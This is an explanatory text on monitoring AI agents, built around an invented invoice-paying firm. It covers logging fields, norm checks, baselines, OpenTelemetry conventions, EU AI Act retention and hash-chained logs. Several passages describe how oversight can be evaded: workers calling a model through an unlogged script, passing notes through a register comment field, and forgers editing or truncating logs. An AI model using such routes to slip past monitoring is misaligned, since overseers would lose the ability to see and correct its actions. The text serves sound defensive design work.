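# Logging, checking and scoring the behaviour of AI agents

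## How recording, checking and scoring fit together

Monitoring an AI agent means recording what it does, checking the record against rules and the agent's earlier conduct, and keeping a running score of the results. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task in a loop, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment system. OpenAI released its first such product, Operator, in January 2025. It ordered groceries or booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) likens language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which make a plan and carry it out with little human involvement.

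An organisation that delegates work cannot see all of it. Economists have studied this situation among people for decades as the principal-agent problem, and the usual remedies are to reward good conduct, watch for bad conduct and punish it. Kolt doubts that these remedies will work well on AI agents that act at very high speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. For monitoring, this doubt seems to apply more to checking actions than to recording them, because a computer can easily log ten thousand payments but deciding whether each one was proper may be difficult.

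### An invented firm and its four norms

The firm in this example is invented, and so is every figure about it. It pays its suppliers' invoices with AI agents. One coordinating agent receives the invoices and starts one worker agent for each; the worker reads the invoice, looks up the supplier, pays and stops. The firm receives 10,000 invoices a day, which makes 10,000 worker runs a day. It has set four norms for its agents, a norm being a stated obligation, prohibition or permission against which someone can check an agent's conduct:

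- N1: A payment over 5,000 euros needs an earlier recorded human approval of the same invoice.
- N2: The bank details must match the supplier register.
- N3: Workers start no other agents.
- N4: Workers exchange messages only with the coordinator.

"The worker" could mean one copy or all workers of that kind. An instance is one running copy of an agent, from its start to its end, so the firm uses 10,000 worker instances a day. They all share one configuration, which is the combination of model version, instructions, tools and permissions. A run is everything that one instance does on one task. An instance ends when its invoice is done, but a careless edit to the shared instructions changes the behaviour of every instance that starts the next morning.

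The firm's software writes log entries as the agents work. It writes an instantiation event when an instance starts, recording who or what started it, its configuration and its task. It writes a coordination event for any delegation, message, handover or shared resource that connects two instances. A trace consists of the linked entries of one run, including those of any instances that run started. The trace of a worker that obeys N3 therefore contains only one instance, while the coordinator's trace includes the traces of all the workers.

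The monitor is the program, model or person that reads and judges traces. A baseline is a statistical description of how an agent or group of agents has behaved so far, such as how many steps a worker usually needs and how long it takes. A score is a number that summarises an agent's record, and the firm updates it as new verdicts arrive.

### Once through the loop

Suppose a supplier sends invoice 4471, for 7,200 euros. At 10:02 the coordinator starts a worker and hands it the invoice, which adds an instantiation event and a coordination event to the log. The worker finds the supplier in the register and pays at 10:04. At 10:31 someone in the accounts department records an approval of the invoice. Which of these events to log is a design choice, and everything later in the loop depends on it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses this choice for AI agents.

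Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, use a small example to show how gaps in the record hide violations. Three robots serve six offices under a norm that forbids moving into an occupied office, and cameras film only some of the corridors. Two of the robots break the norm in corridors without a camera, so a monitor that relies on the filmed moves alone finds no violation. It could have inferred one of them. The third robot starts in office E and is later filmed leaving office A, so it must have set off for A while the first robot was still there. In larger random simulations, a monitor that saw each action with a probability of 60% detected 49% of the violations, and one that also reconstructed unseen actions detected 72%. However, the simulated agents picked their actions at random, and an agent with a reason to prefer unfilmed corridors would be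 harder to catch.

Before anyone judges the record, someone has to confirm that it is complete and unaltered. For invoice 4471, the firm could compare the log with the bank's statement. A payment that appears on the statement but not in the log would mean that the log is incomplete.

The monitor then compares the trace with the norms. N2, N3 and N4 hold because the bank details match the register and the worker started no agents and wrote only to the coordinator. N1 is violated because the payment exceeded 5,000 euros and the approval came 27 minutes too late. The monitor also compares the trace with the baseline and finds nothing unusual, since two minutes and a dozen steps are ordinary for a worker. For most runs, the monitor has to be a program or another model, because at five minutes per trace, people would need 833 hours to read a day's runs, which is the full working day of about 104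 employees.

The verdict goes into a score. Since the instance no longer exists, the score has to belong to something that lasts, most naturally the configuration. Assigning the verdict can be difficult, though. If the coordinator had wrongly told the worker that the approval was in place, the worker would have broken N1, but the coordinator would be at fault. In *Monitoring norms*, a survey of the field, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018) list assigning blame among the challenges that follow the detection of a violation.

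Finally, a person or a program responds. A program might hold all further payments over 5,000 euros, and a person might recall the transfer or rewrite the worker's instructions. The firm might also conclude that the norm is wrong. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a loop that allows for this. One component detects and sanctions violations, and another uses the results, together with information on whether the system is meeting its objectives, to decide whether the norms need to change. After any change, the next day's runs start under the new conditions and the loop repeats.

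### Detecting and blocking

The payment for invoice 4471 had already left when the monitor produced its result. The firm could instead have built its payment system to refuse any transfer over 5,000 euros without an approval on file. Multi-agent researchers call this regimentation, which means making a violation impossible. Criado and Such use "enforcement" to mean reacting to a violation after a monitor has detected it.

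Blocking is mostly the better choice for N1 and N2. A transfer to the wrong account may be impossible to recover by the time anyone reads an alert. But *Governing Governance* (2017) names two drawbacks of relying on blocking. It requires that someone can build the hard constraint, and it leaves no room for exceptional cases where one ought to break the norm, such as speeding in an emergency.

Both drawbacks appear in the invoice firm. To block violations of N4, the firm can remove the tool that lets workers message each other. But if workers can also edit the supplier register, two of them could still leave each other notes in its comment field, and the firm can only close the channels that somebody thought of. Blocking also rules out justified exceptions. Suppose the electricity company will cut the firm off at noon and the only approver is in hospital. A payment that breaks N1 may then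 be the right one, and the firm would rather have the payment and an alert than neither. Blocking also takes away some of the autonomy that the firm wanted from agents in the first place. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) and *Reasoning about Norms Revision* both mention this loss of autonomy.

In security and accounting, a measure can be called a control even if it acts only after harm has begun. Training material from FedVTE, a US government provider of security courses, sorts controls by function into preventive, detective, deterrent and corrective, and gives log monitoring as an example of a detective control. The 2025 revision of *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) rulebook for US federal agencies, puts new emphasis on preventive controls but also adds an appendix with examples of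 both preventive and detective ones.

The usage is sound because most departures continue after the first act. If an edit to the instructions leads one worker in a hundred to pay on outdated bank details, the result is 100 violations of N2 a day. The firm has 100 bad payments to chase if the monitor finds the pattern after one day, and 3,000 if it takes a month. A monitor that reads the trace during a run can act even sooner, halting a worker at its sixth step because of the fifth. This is still detection, since the fifth step has already happened. Detection is a control only if a response follows, so a log that nobody reads does not reduce the number of bad payments.

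The older research also expected detection to deter violations, because its agents have goals and a sanction after one violation discourages the next. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) analyses this for a system whose members monitor each other, spending a token to perform an action and earning tokens by detecting violations. The mechanism achieves perfect enforcement when violations are inadvertent. The paper proves that no equilibrium has perfect enforcement when agents violate the norm deliberately for gain, though a designer can make the probability of a violation as small as desired. Ticket inspectors paid per offender would create a similar problem. If every passenger had a ticket, the inspectors would stop checking, and passengers could then gain by travelling without one.

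Much of this may not carry over to the invoice firm. A worker instance stops existing once it has paid its invoice, and it has no tokens to lose. The firm has to respond through the configuration, by changing what the next instances can do or what instructions they get, and any deterrent effect would be a bonus.

### Two meanings of expected conduct

Saying that a worker behaved as expected can mean that it did what the norms demand or that it did what it usually does. Dastani and colleagues follow Interis in using the social science terms "injunctive norms" for what people should do and "descriptive norms" for what people actually do. In the invoice firm, "norm" refers only to what agents should do, and the baseline describes what they actually do.

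The payment of invoice 4471 broke a norm, but nothing about the run was unusual. Suppose the accounts department records its approvals in one batch at 10:30 each morning, while the workers pay each invoice as soon as it arrives. Then nearly every large payment since the first day has gone out before its approval. The baseline consists of such runs, so a comparison with the past will never flag one of them.

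The opposite happens when a small supplier sends in a scan of a handwritten invoice for 900 euros. The worker needs forty steps instead of twelve, consults the register five times, asks the coordinator twice what a word means and takes eleven minutes. The run is an outlier on every measure in the baseline, but it pays the right sum to the right account and breaks none of the four norms.

The firm needs both comparisons because they miss different faults. Criado and Such, in line with related work, treat everything as permitted unless a norm makes an exception. Under N1 to N4 a worker may therefore pay the same invoice twice: the approval is on file, the bank details match, and the worker has neither started an agent nor written to another worker. The baseline might well catch the double payment, because workers normally pay once, but it cannot catch a fault that was already there when the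 firm started counting. The two kinds of alert also need different treatment, because a breach of N1 is already a finding if the record is right, whereas an unusual run is only a reason to look more closely.

### Where the parts come from

The idea of a norm that software can break comes from research on multi-agent systems, the branch of AI that studies groups of autonomous programs. Jennings argued in 1993 that commitments and conventions are the foundation of coordination among such programs. Later researchers wrote norms in formal logic and defined monitors that read a trace and decide whether it complies. They count even the firms in a supply chain as agents, so their results do not necessarily hold for language models. Dastani and colleagues found in 2018 that most of the architectures treated the monitor as an abstract facility and that few researchers had built one. *Reasoning about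 Norms Revision* assumes a perfect monitor for each norm, an assumption the invoice firm cannot make.

The idea of a baseline came from computer security. The timeline in *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on intrusion detection, starts in 1980, when James P. Anderson wrote in a report for a classified customer that audit records could reveal the misuse of computers. In 1985 the research institute SRI received US Navy funding for a prototype called IDES, the first system to combine statistical techniques with rules. Dorothy Denning's 1986 model kept a profile of each user's past activity, compared new audit records with it, updated it and reported anomalies. The field has since distinguished misuse detection, which looks for signs of known attacks, from anomaly detection, which looks for deviations from normal behaviour. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection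 using Sequences of System Calls*, applied anomaly detection to programs instead of people. They found that short sequences of system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, distinguished well between normal and abnormal operation for several common UNIX programs. This is the closest precedent for a baseline for AI agents, although a UNIX program has a far narrower range of behaviour than a language model with a browser.

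The score is modelled on ratings in online markets. On eBay around the year 2000, buyer and seller could each rate the other 1, 0 or −1 after a sale, and the site showed the running total next to the user's name. This gave two strangers who would never trade again a reason to behave well, because later partners would look at the total. Problems appeared early. Users held back negative ratings for fear of retaliation, sellers could band together to inflate each other's totals, and anyone with a bad record could register again under a new name. The invoice firm avoids retaliation and mutual praise as long as its verdicts come from a monitor that is independent of the agents. It still faces the problem of new names, because each change to the model version or the instructions creates a new configuration with no record of its own. The firm must then decide how much of the old score should carry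 over.

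## Deciding which events to record and how long to keep them

If the firm had logged the payment of invoice 4471 and its approval without their times, the monitor would have found both entries and reported that N1 held. The firm has to decide what to record before anyone knows which questions will come up. It can answer more of them with a fuller record, but that record takes more space and can do more harm if the wrong people get hold of it.

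### The proposal to make agents visible

Chan, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that governing agents requires "visibility", meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. One reason they give is that agents can start other agents. Each additional agent can malfunction or be attacked, and stopping the first agent may require stopping the others. They wrote that no method existed at the time for determining when an agent had created another one. The obvious remedy is to record an instantiation event whenever an agent is started, provided that no agent can start a copy without triggering one.

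Agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs are three ways to track what AI agents do. An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's outputs that shows the other party that an agent is involved, and perhaps which one. It could be a header in a request to a bank's payment system, meaning a line of data that precedes the request itself, or a watermark in an image, although hostile users may easily remove watermarks. Real-time monitoring means analysing an agent's activity as it happens, so that the operator can intervene. Activity logs are stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs, used mainly to investigate incidents afterwards.

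An identifier can also link to further information, which Chan and colleagues call an agent card. The card might describe the underlying system (test results, earlier incidents), the specific instance (who or what started it, its tools, permissions and goals) and the people and companies behind it. If a regulator received complaints about an agent running financial scams, it could match the identifier in the transactions to the card and ask the operator to investigate the agent or shut it down. An instantiation event contains much the same information as the instance part of the card, but the firm keeps it for its own use.

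Real-time monitoring does not require storing data. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message at once without the company keeping a copy of the chat. The invoice firm could do the same for N2 by checking the bank details of each payment and then discarding the data. But the firm also needs logs, because without them it would have nothing to check a verdict against if a supplier or an employee disputed it, and because both the baseline and the score depend on past runs. Chan and colleagues do not recommend adopting any of the three measures immediately, because they want more research on feasibility and on the harm the measures could do.

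### The fields of the two events

An instantiation event needs seven fields. The examples come from a worker that the firm starts for invoice 4519.

| Field | Example | Why the firm records it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance identifier | w1 | It links all the entries of one run |
| Parent | c1 | N3 is about who started whom |
| Configuration | worker-23 | It determines which baseline applies and which score the verdict enters |
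| Accountable person | Head of accounts payable | Somebody has to answer for the run |
| Task | Pay invoice 4519 | The monitor has to match payment, invoice and approval for N1 |
| Permissions | Read the register, make payments | A misused permission calls for a different repair from one that was too wide |
| Time | 11:15:02 | N1 is about what came first |

A coordination event needs the following fields.

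| Field | Example | Why the firm records it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | w2, w3 | N4 restricts who may write to whom |
| Kind | Handover | A delegation creates responsibilities that a mere message may not |
| Content, or its hash | "Pages 1–20: ..." | The text may explain a later mistake |
| Authority | Invoice 4519 | The sender needs a task or an approval on which to act |
| Time | 11:17:05 | The monitor has to put messages and actions in order |

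The configuration field holds only a label, such as "worker-23", so the firm has to keep every old configuration at least as long as the logs that refer to it. Otherwise it can't look up what the label stands for. The firm should also change the label whenever any part of the configuration changes, so that it doesn't mix runs from before and after the change in one baseline.

The accountable person has to be a human or a role that a human holds. If one worker starts another, the first is the second's parent, but the accountable person stays the same. Without this field, an investigator tracing a bad payment from agent to agent may end up at a scheduling program that starts the coordinator every morning.

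A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find a different text that gives it too. A firm that stores only a message's hash can later check whether a copy matches the original, but it cannot recover the text from the hash. This is enough for N4, because the monitor only needs the sender and the receiver, but not for finding out whether the coordinator wrongly told a worker that an approval was in place. Hashes also protect short messages poorly. If the message can only be "approved" or "not approved", anyone can hash both and see which one matches, unless the firm includes a secret key in the computation.

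The authority field helps with this kind of mistake. A coordinator that tells a worker to pay 7,200 euros would have to cite an approval, and the monitor could look up whether it exists. The software that delivers the message should do the lookup, because a coordinator that is wrong about the approval will probably also fill in the field wrongly if left to do it itself.

The firm also has to log payments and approvals, which are neither instantiation nor coordination events, because N1 and N2 depend on the amount, the account and the time of approval. The amount and the account are arguments of the worker's call to the payment tool. The time of approval comes from a system that people in the accounts department use.

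### Invoice 4519 in the log

Invoice 4519 is for 3,100 euros, so N1 does not apply. The supplier has sent a forty-page scan, and the worker starts two copies of itself, each to read half. The table leaves out the accountable person and most permissions.

| Time | Event | Parent or sender | Instance or receiver | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00:00 | Start | scheduler | c1 | coordinator-8; today's invoices |
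| 11:15:02 | Start | c1 | w1 | worker-23; invoice 4519; may pay |
| 11:15:02 | Delegation | c1 | w1 | hash 9f3a; authority: today's invoices |
| 11:15:40 | Start | w1 | w2 | worker-23; pages 1–20; may pay |
| 11:15:40 | Delegation | w1 | w2 | hash 41c7; authority: invoice 4519 |
| 11:15:41 | Start | w1 | w3 | worker-23; pages 21–40; may pay |
| 11:15:41 | Delegation | w1 | w3 | hash d05e; authority: invoice 4519 |
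| 11:17:05 | Handover | w2 | w3 | hash 77b2; authority: invoice 4519 |
| 11:18:10 | Handover | w3 | w1 | hash c819; authority: invoice 4519 |
| 11:18:32 | Payment | w1 | bank | 3,100 euros; account matches register |

To find out who started whom, a program takes the four start entries and draws a line from each parent to the instance it started. The result is a tree:

```
scheduler
└── c1   today's invoices
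    └── w1   invoice 4519
        ├── w2   pages 1–20
        └── w3   pages 21–40
```

The program can build the tree without the times, which is useful because two machines' clocks can easily differ by a second.

The payment was correct, so a monitor that checked only payments would find nothing wrong, but the tree shows that w1 broke N3 twice. The two handovers between workers broke N4. If a delegation also counts as a message, N4 was broken four times, and whoever wrote the norm should have specified whether it does. The permissions were also too broad. Because w2 and w3 share w1's configuration, all three could have paid the invoice, although two of them only had to read pages.

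The tree is also useful for stopping agents. To halt work on this invoice at 11:16, the firm would have had to stop w2 and w3 as well as w1. Without the parent field, w2 and w3 would look like any others of the day's 10,000 workers.

All of this assumes that the software that starts the instances writes the parent field. If w1 had written a small script to call the model provider directly and used the answer, the log would have no record of it. Whether the firm notices such a call depends on where and how it records events.

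### Where to record

Wang, Sun and colleagues offer a useful vocabulary for this in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (November 2026), a survey of 90 studies. They searched five digital libraries for work from 2023 to August 2026 and found 117 candidates. They kept studies that dealt directly with the records language-model agents produce while running, contributed something to recording, structuring or analysing those records, and gave enough detail for a comparison. They then added recent papers by hand from the field's major conferences and journals.

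A table in the survey compares 16 logging approaches on ten yes-or-no criteria. Three criteria concern where an approach records: the whole run, single calls to models and tools, or communication between agents or system components. Five concern what it records: context, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. The last two concern how it records, from inside the agent's software or at an outside boundary.

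Each location misses something if the firm uses it alone. Recording at the level of the whole run gives the order of the steps and ties them to one invoice, but nobody can check N2 against the entries if they are only summaries such as "looked up supplier" and "paid". Recording single calls gives the account number and the amount, but does not show that two payments belong to the same invoice. Recording communication covers N4 and the delegations, but misses whatever a worker does on its own, including paying.

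Wang and colleagues find that existing approaches cover local activity well but communication less consistently. They point out that recording both ends of an exchange is not enough. In the invoice firm, the log might contain one entry showing that w2 wrote a note and another showing that w3 read one. Unless both entries include an identifier for that note, the monitor can only match them by time, and with thousands of workers active in a day, it will often match them incorrectly. The coordination event solves this by recording the sender and receiver in one entry.

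Reasoning and permissions also appear in fewer approaches than inputs, outputs and timing do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the effort involved. Software can copy a call's inputs and outputs as they pass, but someone has to deliberately expose the reasoning or connect the permission to the action. The gap seems easy to close for permissions, because the firm sets them when it starts an instance and can record them then. One system in the survey, by Mishra and colleagues, links each action to the delegation and authorisation behind it.

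Reasoning is harder to record. The Watson approach reconstructs an agent's probable reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but Wang and colleagues note that this reasoning is inferred, so it is less direct evidence than anything the agent itself produced. Even the reasoning an agent writes down is only model output and may not explain why the agent acted. The invoice firm should store written reasoning if it is available, but it would be unwise to write a norm whose verdict depends on it.

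The survey covers mostly research systems. Wang and colleagues left out industrial documentation and papers introducing a tool when these gave too little technical and empirical detail, so commercial products may do better or worse than the 16 approaches in the table. A "yes" in the table means only that an approach records that kind of information, so the firm would still have to test whether it does so every time.

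### Inside the framework or at the boundary

Most approaches record from inside the software that runs the agents. The developer wraps the functions that call a model or a tool, so that each call also writes a log entry. ReDel, a system in the survey built for agents that start other agents, works this way. It records each agent's creation, state changes, messages and model calls, as well as the relationships between agents as they form. Developers can also add their own events. A ReDel log would therefore contain the tree for invoice 4519 with little extra work.

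This method covers only what passes through the instrumented software. If w1 wrote a script to call the model provider directly, the script would produce no creation event. The log would also omit an agent that runs on another company's service, or a tool that someone added without wrapping it.

The alternative is to intercept activity at a boundary the agent has to cross. AgentSight does this in the operating system using eBPF, a Linux facility for running small observation programs inside the system's core. It places probes where programs encrypt their network traffic and where they ask the system for files or new processes. It can therefore record both the exchange with the language model and its effects on the machine without changing the agent's code. If w1 ran its script on a machine with these probes, the log would at least show a new process and a conversation with the model.

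This method does not capture what an action means, because the operating system tracks processes and files and has no record that a particular process is the worker for invoice 4519. Somebody has to connect the two records, for instance by matching process numbers and times, and Wang and colleagues describe this extra work as the general drawback of recording from outside. The probes also cover only the machines on which the firm can install them. The method is becoming easier to adopt. OpenTelemetry (2026), an open-source project that maintains common formats for such records, announced version 1.0.0 of its own eBPF tool on 30 October. The tool works with running Linux applications without changes to their source code.

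A middle option is a gateway, a server through which the firm routes all calls to models and tools. It can record which model answered, how long the answer took and what it cost, and it can refuse a call. Wang (2026), writing for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, concedes that a gateway does not produce a complete trace, because it misses planning and tool use inside the application and any call that bypasses it. This is probably a fair account, since vendors have little reason to exaggerate the gaps in their own product.

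The invoice firm would do best to combine the two methods. The framework records the parent, the task and the configuration. The gateway keeps a second record, which workers cannot bypass as long as the network blocks every other route to a model. The firm can compare the two records to check that the log is complete. Few of the approaches in the survey combine rich internal context with outside observation, so the firm might have to build the connection itself.

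### What the OpenTelemetry conventions specify

A firm that uses software from several vendors also needs the vendors to use the same field names. OpenTelemetry is the main attempt to standardise these names. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. A span can have a parent span, so spans form a tree, as the start entries above do. Web software has long had standard spans for requests and database queries, but Greptime (2026), a database vendor, points out that there was no equivalent for calling an agent.

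OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define one span for creating an agent and another for invoking it. The invocation span is the closer match to an instantiation event, because the creation span applies mainly to remote agent services, where a developer registers an agent once and then calls it many times. If the invoice firm used such a service, it might produce a single creation span for worker-23 and then 10,000 invocation spans a day.

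The fields match only in part. Both spans require the name of the operation and the provider. They also require the agent's identifier, name and version and the requested model, if these are available or applicable. The invocation span also has a field for the call's conversation, and recommended fields for the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) and the model that answered. Recording the model that answered is valuable for the baseline, since a firm may request "gpt-4" and get a particular dated version of it. The creation span has no dedicated field for an accountable person, a task or permissions. The firm can add such fields itself, but two vendors that do so will probably choose different names.

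By default, the standard tools do not record the full text of the agent's instructions or the messages it receives. This text is "opt-in", so the operator has to switch it on. A firm that keeps the default settings may therefore find out after an incident that it has the duration and token count of every call but not the text.

The conventions are also still changing. A later edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, from April 2026, distinguishes invoking a remote agent from invoking one in the same program and adds a span for whole workflows. In June the project moved the conventions to their own repository. According to TrueFoundry's Wang, they were still marked "Development" on 21 August and had no official release. He recommends that firms treat the fields they emit as a versioned interface and test it.

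OpenTelemetry asks existing tools to keep emitting the older format unless the operator chooses the new one, so two compliant tools in one firm may use different names for the same thing. This matters more for monitoring than for debugging, because an engineer would notice an empty chart, but a norm check that looks for a field under its old name may find no violations from the day of the change. Wang and colleagues add in their survey that records with the same structure need not have the same meaning. One vendor might log a payment when the worker requests it and another when the bank confirms it, so checking N1 could give different results for the same invoice.

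Of the three measures in *Visibility into AI Agents*, logging seems to have made the most progress since 2024. Some agent frameworks already logged certain actions then, and there are now shared but unfinished conventions and a research literature. The conventions include a standard event for recording a monitor's verdict, with a score and an explanation. Identifying agents to outsiders has progressed less. The agent identifier in an OpenTelemetry span goes into the operator's own records, so a bank that receives a transfer does not learn from it that an agent was involved. Good governance in firms also lags behind the tools. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 Deloitte report in which 74% of the surveyed companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, while 21% said they had a mature governance model for them. The companies rated themselves, so the 21% figure may be too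 high.

### How much to store

Storage is the objection to detailed logs that firms can check most easily. Suppose that the metadata of one run, meaning all the fields above without the text of messages and documents, takes 40 KB, and that the full text takes 600 KB. With 10,000 runs a day and a retention period of six months, or 183 days:

| | Per run | Per day | Over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
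| Metadata | 40 KB | 0.4 GB | 73 GB |
| Full text | 600 KB | 6 GB | 1.1 TB |

The full text takes fifteen times as much space, but 1.1 TB still fits on one ordinary hard disk. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing it would cost about 22 dollars a month. Services that make logs searchable cost more than plain storage, but for a firm of this size, disk space alone is no reason to discard the text. Agents that work for hours on one task and read large files would produce far more text per run, so they would need a separate estimate.

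A common way to save space is to keep only a sample of the traces. The OpenTelemetry conventions allow for this and list the fields that a tool should provide at the start of a span because they can affect whether it is kept. Sampling can be enough to detect a frequent error. If a bad edit causes 100 wrong payments a day and the firm keeps a random tenth of all runs, the day's sample is practically certain to include at least one of them (the chance of missing all 100 is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000). But the sample would miss a single wrong payment nine times out of ten, so checking a norm on every run requires recording every run.

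Varying the detail makes more sense. The firm could keep the metadata of all runs for six months, the full text of all runs for 30 days, and the full text of flagged runs for six months. If the monitor flags 1% of runs, that comes to 73 GB of metadata, 180 GB of recent text and about 9 GB of older flagged text, roughly a quarter of the space needed to keep everything. The drawback is that the firm keeps a run's text beyond 30 days only if the monitor has flagged it by then. If the firm learns in the fourth month that the coordinator has been misquoting approvals, it will have lost the unflagged messages from the first month.

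Chan and colleagues also suggest recording only actions above a certain significance. This would be a poor way for the invoice firm to reduce its logs, because the actions that explain a violation are often small. The payment of 7,200 euros would be recorded under any reasonable threshold, but the message that led the worker to make it might be only one line long and be left out.

### How long to keep the logs

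Logs should be kept for longer than problems take to surface. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's effects may appear only after it has stopped running, and that its user may by then have started another with the same inputs and memory. In their example, an agent screens applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire, and a bias in its decisions might become apparent only after the company has hired many people. They conclude that logs may have to long outlast the agent, and that investigators may have to combine an agent's logs with its successor's.

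A worker in the invoice firm exists for a few minutes, but a double payment may not be found until the annual audit. To cover a full year plus the month of the audit, the firm would need to keep about 395 days of logs, which comes to 158 GB of metadata or 2.4 TB of full text. The firm also has to keep the old configurations available for that long.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and must help its supplier and the organisation using it to monitor it. For most systems the article does not specify which fields to record, but for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to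 a match and the people who verified the result.

Articles 19 and 26(6) govern retention. Article 19 applies to providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market or into service under their own name. Article 26(6) applies to deployers, who use a system in their work. Providers and deployers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

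The EU's 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Paying suppliers' invoices is not on that list, so the invoice firm would probably have no duty to log under these articles. That would change if it used similar agents to filter job applications, which is on the list. A firm that built such an agent for its own use could be both provider and deployer. Because deployers must keep only the logs "under their control", a firm that rents its agent may have neither the duty to keep logs nor the chance to read them if they exist only on the vendor's servers. Chan and colleagues report that some cloud providers offered business customers language models without logging, and that Google's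 version of this option kept logs for 72 hours. An investigation that started in the second week would find nothing there, so a firm that wants evidence has to keep its own logs.

### Privacy and power

Records used to investigate an agent can also expose private information about people. Chan and colleagues expect that if agents take over many human activities, information about the agents will be almost equivalent to information about their users. Agents may be easier to watch than people, because most of their activity runs through a few operators. A government or an operator could abuse this information for surveillance. In Europe, an agent's log may also count as personal data, for example if the agent has access to files that identify people.

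The invoice firm's log contains the names and bank details of suppliers who work alone, and whatever they wrote on their invoices. It also contains data about employees. A manager could use the approval times to work out when the approver starts work, how long she takes for lunch and how quickly she decides, although nobody set up the log for that purpose. European data protection law limits how long an organisation may keep personal data to what its purpose requires, so the firm has to justify both the 395-day and the six-month retention periods.

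Chan and colleagues suggest collecting data in proportion to the risk of the activity and limiting both the detail and the amount that each reader can see. A reader may get only totals, records without names, or records with names. Access may be full, limited to approved searches, or limited to single records for which the reader has to give a compelling reason. They cite the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which collects identifying information only about traders above a certain volume. The invoice firm could let the monitoring program read everything, give managers daily totals, and release the full trace of an invoice to an investigator on request. This takes little effort and would remove most of the danger to the approver. It would not help if the monitoring program leaks data, or if the person who grants the requests is the one who wants to watch her.

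The concern about power applies mainly to schemes that go beyond one firm. Some people will run agents on rented or private computers, outside the reach of any operator. Chan and colleagues consider two ways of covering these agents. Companies that rent out computing power could ask large customers to prove that they keep logs, and providers of tools such as payment systems could refuse agents that lack a trusted identifier. Both would give a few companies a lot of influence. Since a handful of providers dominate the market for computing power, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. If useful tools accepted only agents from certified operators, users would have to go to those operators, even if the operators logged far more than necessary.

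The remedies they propose are voluntary standards at first, open-source software that lets anyone add an identifier, and independent bodies to certify that identifiers are valid. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates for secure websites. Regulators could require identifiers only for dangerous tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, and only from businesses above a certain size. Courts could consider good logging when deciding liability, so that nobody would have to ban agents without it.

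Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people who use agents for fraud will not adopt voluntary standards. The remedies would therefore protect honest users from excessive monitoring better than they would expose dishonest ones. This is less of a problem for a firm that monitors its own agents, because it can impose logging on all of them. But the people who run the firm's agents usually also run the log, and they may have reasons to change it.

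## Showing that the record is complete and unaltered

The approval for invoice 4471 came 27 minutes after the payment. Someone who wanted to hide this could change the approval time in the log from 10:31 to 10:03, or delete the payment entry. They could also have programmed the logging software beforehand to write a false time. An investigator therefore has to find out whether anyone has changed an entry, whether any entries are missing, and whether each entry was true when it was written.

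These checks need different techniques. Hashes and signatures reveal changes. Finding missing entries requires comparing the record with a second one that somebody else keeps. To check whether an entry is true, the firm can ask the party that received the payment or get proof of which logging program was running, though neither is conclusive. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows a similar distinction from the auditing standard ISA 315, which separates "occurrence" (the recorded events happened) from "completeness" (the record contains every event).

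### Chaining the entries together

In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Most real systems use SHA-256, which is impractical to work out by hand, so the example below uses a simpler function. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the payment amount, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new hash. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

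| Entry | Payment in euros | Calculation | Hash (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,100 | 31 × 0 + 3,100 = 3,100 | 109 |
| 2 | 7,200 | 31 × 109 + 7,200 = 10,579 | 609 |
| 3 | 900 | 31 × 609 + 900 = 19,779 | 836 |

Suppose a forger changes the second payment to 4,200 euros, so that N1 no longer applies to it. A checking program recomputes the chain from the top. Entry 1 gives 109, which matches the log. Entry 2 now gives 600, but the log has 609, so the check fails there. If the forger also replaces 609 with 600, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because it now gives 557 but the log has 836.

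The forger can then replace 836 with 557, which makes the log consistent again, so the check passes. Cutting off the end is even easier, because no later hash depends on the last entry. A log that contains only entries 1 and 2, with the hashes 109 and 609, passes every check. In both cases, the only way to expose the forgery is to compare the log with a copy of the number 836 that the forger couldn't reach.

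With the toy function, a payment of 8,197 euros would give the same hash as one of 7,200. Anyone can find such a pair in a minute, but nobody has found one for SHA-256.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured the gap at the end of the chain by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. Checking the chain exposed the changes at every position except the last event. They also tested a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log with the same beginning and shows each to a different person. Both versions are valid chains, so only a comparison with a hash stored elsewhere exposed the fork.

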